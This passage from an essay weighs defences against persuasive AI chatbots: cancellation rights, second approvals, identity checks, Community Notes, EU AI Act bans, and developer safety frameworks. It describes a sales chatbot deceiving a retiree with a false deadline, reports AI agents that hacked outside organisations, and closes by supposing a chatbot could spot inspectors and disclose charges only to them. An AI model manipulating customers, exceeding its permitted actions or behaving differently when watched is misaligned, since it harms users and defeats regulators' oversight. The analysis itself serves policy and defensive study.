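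*The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, an account by the researchers behind the carbon tax experiment, reports that they could eliminate this effect, in part by saying plainly that nudges were unlikely to solve the problem. People who read this still supported the nudge. Governments could be equally plain about the limits of AI literacy lessons.

Other researchers dispute the distinction. Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, finds the two frames unhelpful and says that Chater and Loewenstein ignore politics, since systemic policies require laws. Kristal and Davidai (2023) also call the choice a false dichotomy, but their alternative also counts against boosting. They distinguish individual policies that change behaviour directly, which they consider effective, from those that try to educate people, which they consider ineffective.

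Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, defends boosts as one of several complementary measures. He notes that regulation lags behind technology, because a digital platform can change its algorithms overnight, and that some regulations are politically impossible. He also thinks compulsory schooling may be the most successful systemic boost ever. In their reply, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) doubt that boosts do much for the problems they discuss, but they value education in general because educated citizens are more likely to vote for wise policies.

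Hertwig's point about timing is especially strong for AI persuaders, whose owners can change them with a few lines of instructions. But Chater and Loewenstein also weaken the argument for filters. They compare mental limits to physical ones, noting that people survive the cold with houses and heating, not tougher bodies. Fixed human limits are as much a reason to change the rules as to build filters, though advocates of filters conclude from them that only a better machine can help.

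The remedies may work better together. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI errors spread, finds that regulation and checking by users complement each other in its model. But experts disagree about priorities. In the survey reported in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 30 percent chose government regulation as the most effective of five remedies and 15 percent as the least effective. For media literacy, the figures were 26 and 24 percent respectively.

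### Cancellation rights and waiting periods

The retired woman's 14-day right to cancel helps her only if she changes her mind in time. Roughly a third to two fifths of the persuasive effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments, and about 15 percent after five to ten months in the 2026 experiment.

None of these experiments measured attitudes on day 14. Suppose 39 percent of the effect remains after 30 days and that it fades at a constant daily rate. The share left after *t* days is then

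0.39^(*t*/30),

which gives 64 percent after 14 days. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the woman starts at 55, signs above 70, and moves 10 points with the original persuader. Suppose that, if a stronger persuader gets her to sign, she cancels once she falls below 70.

| Persuader's strength | When she signs | After 14 days | After 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the original | 75 | 68 | 63 |
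| Three times the original | 85 | 74 | 67 |
| Four times the original | 95 | 81 | 71 |

On these assumptions, a 14-day right protects her from a persuader twice as strong as the original but not from one three times as strong. A 30-day right protects her from both, but not from one four times as strong. As persuaders improve, she keeps the same right but becomes less likely to use it in time.

Persuasion probably doesn't fade at a constant rate. A constant rate would leave less than 1 percent of the effect after five months, far less than the 2026 experiment found, so the effect may fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If all of the first month's fading happened within two weeks, only 39 percent of the effect would remain on day 14, and the two-week right would also work against the persuader three times as strong.

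Political attitudes may be a poor guide to purchases in any case, because a buyer may defend a decision she has already made, or regret it as soon as the money leaves her account. Even if the woman's enthusiasm fades, she won't learn about the exit charge unless she reads the contract or talks to somebody who has. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the chatbot writes to her again on day 10, which could restore the effect.

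A waiting period before a sale takes effect can protect more people than a right to cancel afterwards, provided the sale lapses when the customer does nothing. Suppose 100 people buy a service plan, 40 of them stop wanting it within two weeks, and half of those 40 never cancel. A right to cancel helps 20 people. If the sale instead lapses unless the customer confirms it after two weeks, all 40 avoid the purchase. However, some of the 60 who still want the plan may forget to confirm, and a delay doesn't suit someone who needs a loan or an insurance policy today.

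### A second approval

Companies and banks can require two people to approve an important decision. If a persuader has a 20 percent chance of deceiving each of them, and the two decide independently, it has a 4 percent chance of deceiving both. If its chance with each rises to 50 percent, its chance of deceiving both rises to 25 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 81 percent. A second approval therefore reduces the risk fivefold against a weak persuader but by only a tenth against a very strong one.

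A second person's check is more reliable if that person never hears the persuader's arguments. A bank employee who asks only whether the contract contains an exit charge, and whether the customer knows the amount, gives the chatbot no chance to argue. The same rule could apply to a relative whom the customer has named to approve her transfers above 5,000 euros. But if she repeats the chatbot's arguments when she asks for approval, they reach the relative too.

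A fraud at the engineering company Arup shows why this separation matters. Ginis and Klein, in an opinion article, describe how the company lost $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024 after an employee joined a video conference in which AI had generated all the other participants. A second approver in the same meeting would have seen the same fake colleagues, but an approver who had to phone the supposed sender on a number from the company directory would not have relied on anything said in the meeting.

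### Checks on identity and reach

A persuader has to reach people before it can convince them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers attention a more important bottleneck than persuasiveness. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is much smaller than the cost of writing the messages alone would suggest.

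Identity checks can make it harder for persuaders to reach people. A platform that verifies advertisers can stop one company from posing as a thousand customers and keep out sellers it has banned. More persuasive arguments don't defeat such a check, although better forged documents might.

Institutional defences have a poor record so far. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act in its handling of scam advertisements. According to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, investigators found millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission wants Meta to strengthen its checks on who is behind an advertisement. Meta rejects the findings and says that it already verifies advertisers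 and removed 159 million scam advertisements in the last year. The Commission's findings and Meta's account of its work could both be true, since a company can remove many scams and still miss millions.

Identity checks wouldn't protect the retired woman, because the finance company is real and uses its own name.

### Deciding in groups

Groups can correct their members' mistakes. Chater and Loewenstein point to competition in science and the opposing sides in a court case as partial remedies for confirmation bias, because each side has a reason to look for the other's errors.

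Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that majority voting can improve on individual judgment or make it worse. If 11 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 75 percent of the time. If a persuader lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only 25 percent of the time, which is worse than any member would do alone. If the persuader lowers the chance for just three of the 11, the majority is still right 62 percent of the time.

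A group therefore protects people best when most of its members haven't talked to the persuader. That is true of a family discussing the savings plan over lunch, but not of a public whose members all use the same assistant. The theorem doesn't account for discussion, in which the others might talk the woman out of the plan, or she might convince them by repeating the chatbot's best arguments.

### Community Notes

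The social network X lets its users correct each other through Community Notes. Users propose notes on misleading posts, and a note becomes visible only if people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past agree that it is helpful.

Once the notes appear, they reduce the spread of false posts. Researchers who followed 40,074 posts with proposed notes estimated that attaching a note reduced further reposts by 45.7 percent, likes by 43.5 percent and views by 14.0 percent. They had no randomised comparison, so they used posts with similar histories to estimate what would have happened without the note.

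However, notes often arrive too late to reduce a post's total reach by much. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note, whereas most views come within the first hours. If a post gets 80 percent of its reposts before the note appears, a 45.7 percent cut in the rest reduces the total by only 9 percent. This may explain why another analysis found no evidence that introducing Community Notes significantly reduced overall engagement with misleading posts.

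Coverage is also limited. ISD sampled false claims with high engagement during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and found that only 10 percent received a visible note, and that those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. If false posts were equally popular and each note reduced a post's total reposts by 9 percent, notes on a tenth of them would reduce reposts of false claims by about 1 percent.

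A stronger persuader could weaken this defence by producing misleading posts faster than volunteers can check them, or by convincing the people who rate the notes. The rule that people with opposing views must agree protects against a persuader that wins over only one side, but it also makes notes harder to obtain on polarising topics. AI could also help the defenders by drafting notes within minutes for people to rate. Community Notes can correct only what other people can see, so it cannot correct the sales chatbot's private messages.

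### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

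The false midnight deadline is deceptive, and a charge of 6,400 euros might count as significant harm to a retired person. But a regulator would also have to show that she wouldn't have signed without the deception. The ban would be hard to apply to an accurate but one-sided argument, although AI's advantage seems to come largely from such arguments. CETEP identifies another gap. A system designed to hold people's attention or reinforce what they already believe can manipulate them gradually, even if no single message would count as manipulative.

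The AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. Fines for a banned practice can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities supervise most AI systems other than general-purpose models, so the woman's complaint would probably go to an authority in her own country.

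The enforcement reported up to early December 2026 concerned other matters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). A new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Commission sent questions about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

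### Disclosure laws

Under the AI Act, companies that fail to tell people they are talking to a machine can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law requires the less effective disclosure, because in the experiments such a label did not measurably reduce persuasion, while a statement of the chatbot's aim and instructions did.

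The duty to mark AI-generated content may be more useful. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since 2 December even generative systems released before August 2026 must mark their output in machine-readable form. A filter could use these marks to distinguish AI-written messages from human ones without guessing, but the marks wouldn't show who wrote the chatbot's instructions or what those instructions were.

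Several US states regulate chatbots. Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer laws mainly concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists California's SB 243, New York's companion chatbot law and Connecticut's SB 5. SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Injured users can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that sells savings plans.

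None of these disclosure duties becomes stricter as chatbots become more persuasive.

### What AI developers promise

In their safety frameworks, some developers name dangerous abilities to test for and promise extra precautions once a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Such a model must undergo a safety review before release.

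OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The December 2023 version had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

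However, OpenAI can't ignore the risk in Europe. Help Net Security lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address. The AI Office can demand documents, test these models and fine their providers.

Unlike most institutional defences, thresholds are meant to tighten as persuaders improve. But a threshold for severe, large-scale harm isn't designed to prevent one bad sale. Developers also largely test their own models, and a threshold at a leading developer doesn't restrict a seller who trains a small open model to persuade, as researchers did in the 2025 experiments.

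### Institutions consist of people

Every institutional defence relies on people who could be persuaded themselves. Legislators decide how long a cancellation period lasts, bank employees approve exceptions, and judges interpret "significant harm". Chater and Loewenstein describe how tobacco companies spent decades contesting effective measures against smoking, and warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A company could now use chatbots to make a patient, well-informed case to every legislator for a shorter cancellation period. The rule works however persuasive a seller is, but legislators could be persuaded to repeal it.

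Rules are partly protected against persuasion because changing one usually takes many people, some time and a public debate in which opponents can reply. A persuader that can convince a customer in minutes may need years to change a law. But bad rules are equally slow to change. Johnson and Dana, commenting on Chater and Loewenstein, caution that "poor nudging can waste resources; poor regulation can lay waste to us all."

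Simon notes that governments could also use persuaders to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking, and that politicians could use them to steer votes. A government that restricts private persuaders but exempts its own would have fewer competitors for the public's attention. If campaigns must disclose who runs a chatbot and what it is meant to achieve, the rules would need to cover ministries as well as companies.

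Private conversations are a further problem, because institutions can act only on what they learn about. An article in Daily Maverick points out that people often rely on the press and public outcry to expose false political claims, but a personalised chat has only one reader. Ginis and Klein add that victims of manipulation are often the last to notice it. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss many important cases.

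Regulators could look for manipulation by posing as customers. CETEP recommends a similar method for social media, in which researchers create artificial user profiles and record what a platform shows them. An inspector could pose as 500 invented retirees with different savings and count how often a sales chatbot mentioned the exit charge. Platforms sometimes detect and block such profiles, and the results go out of date when the system changes. A chatbot that could recognise inspectors might also mention the charge only to them.
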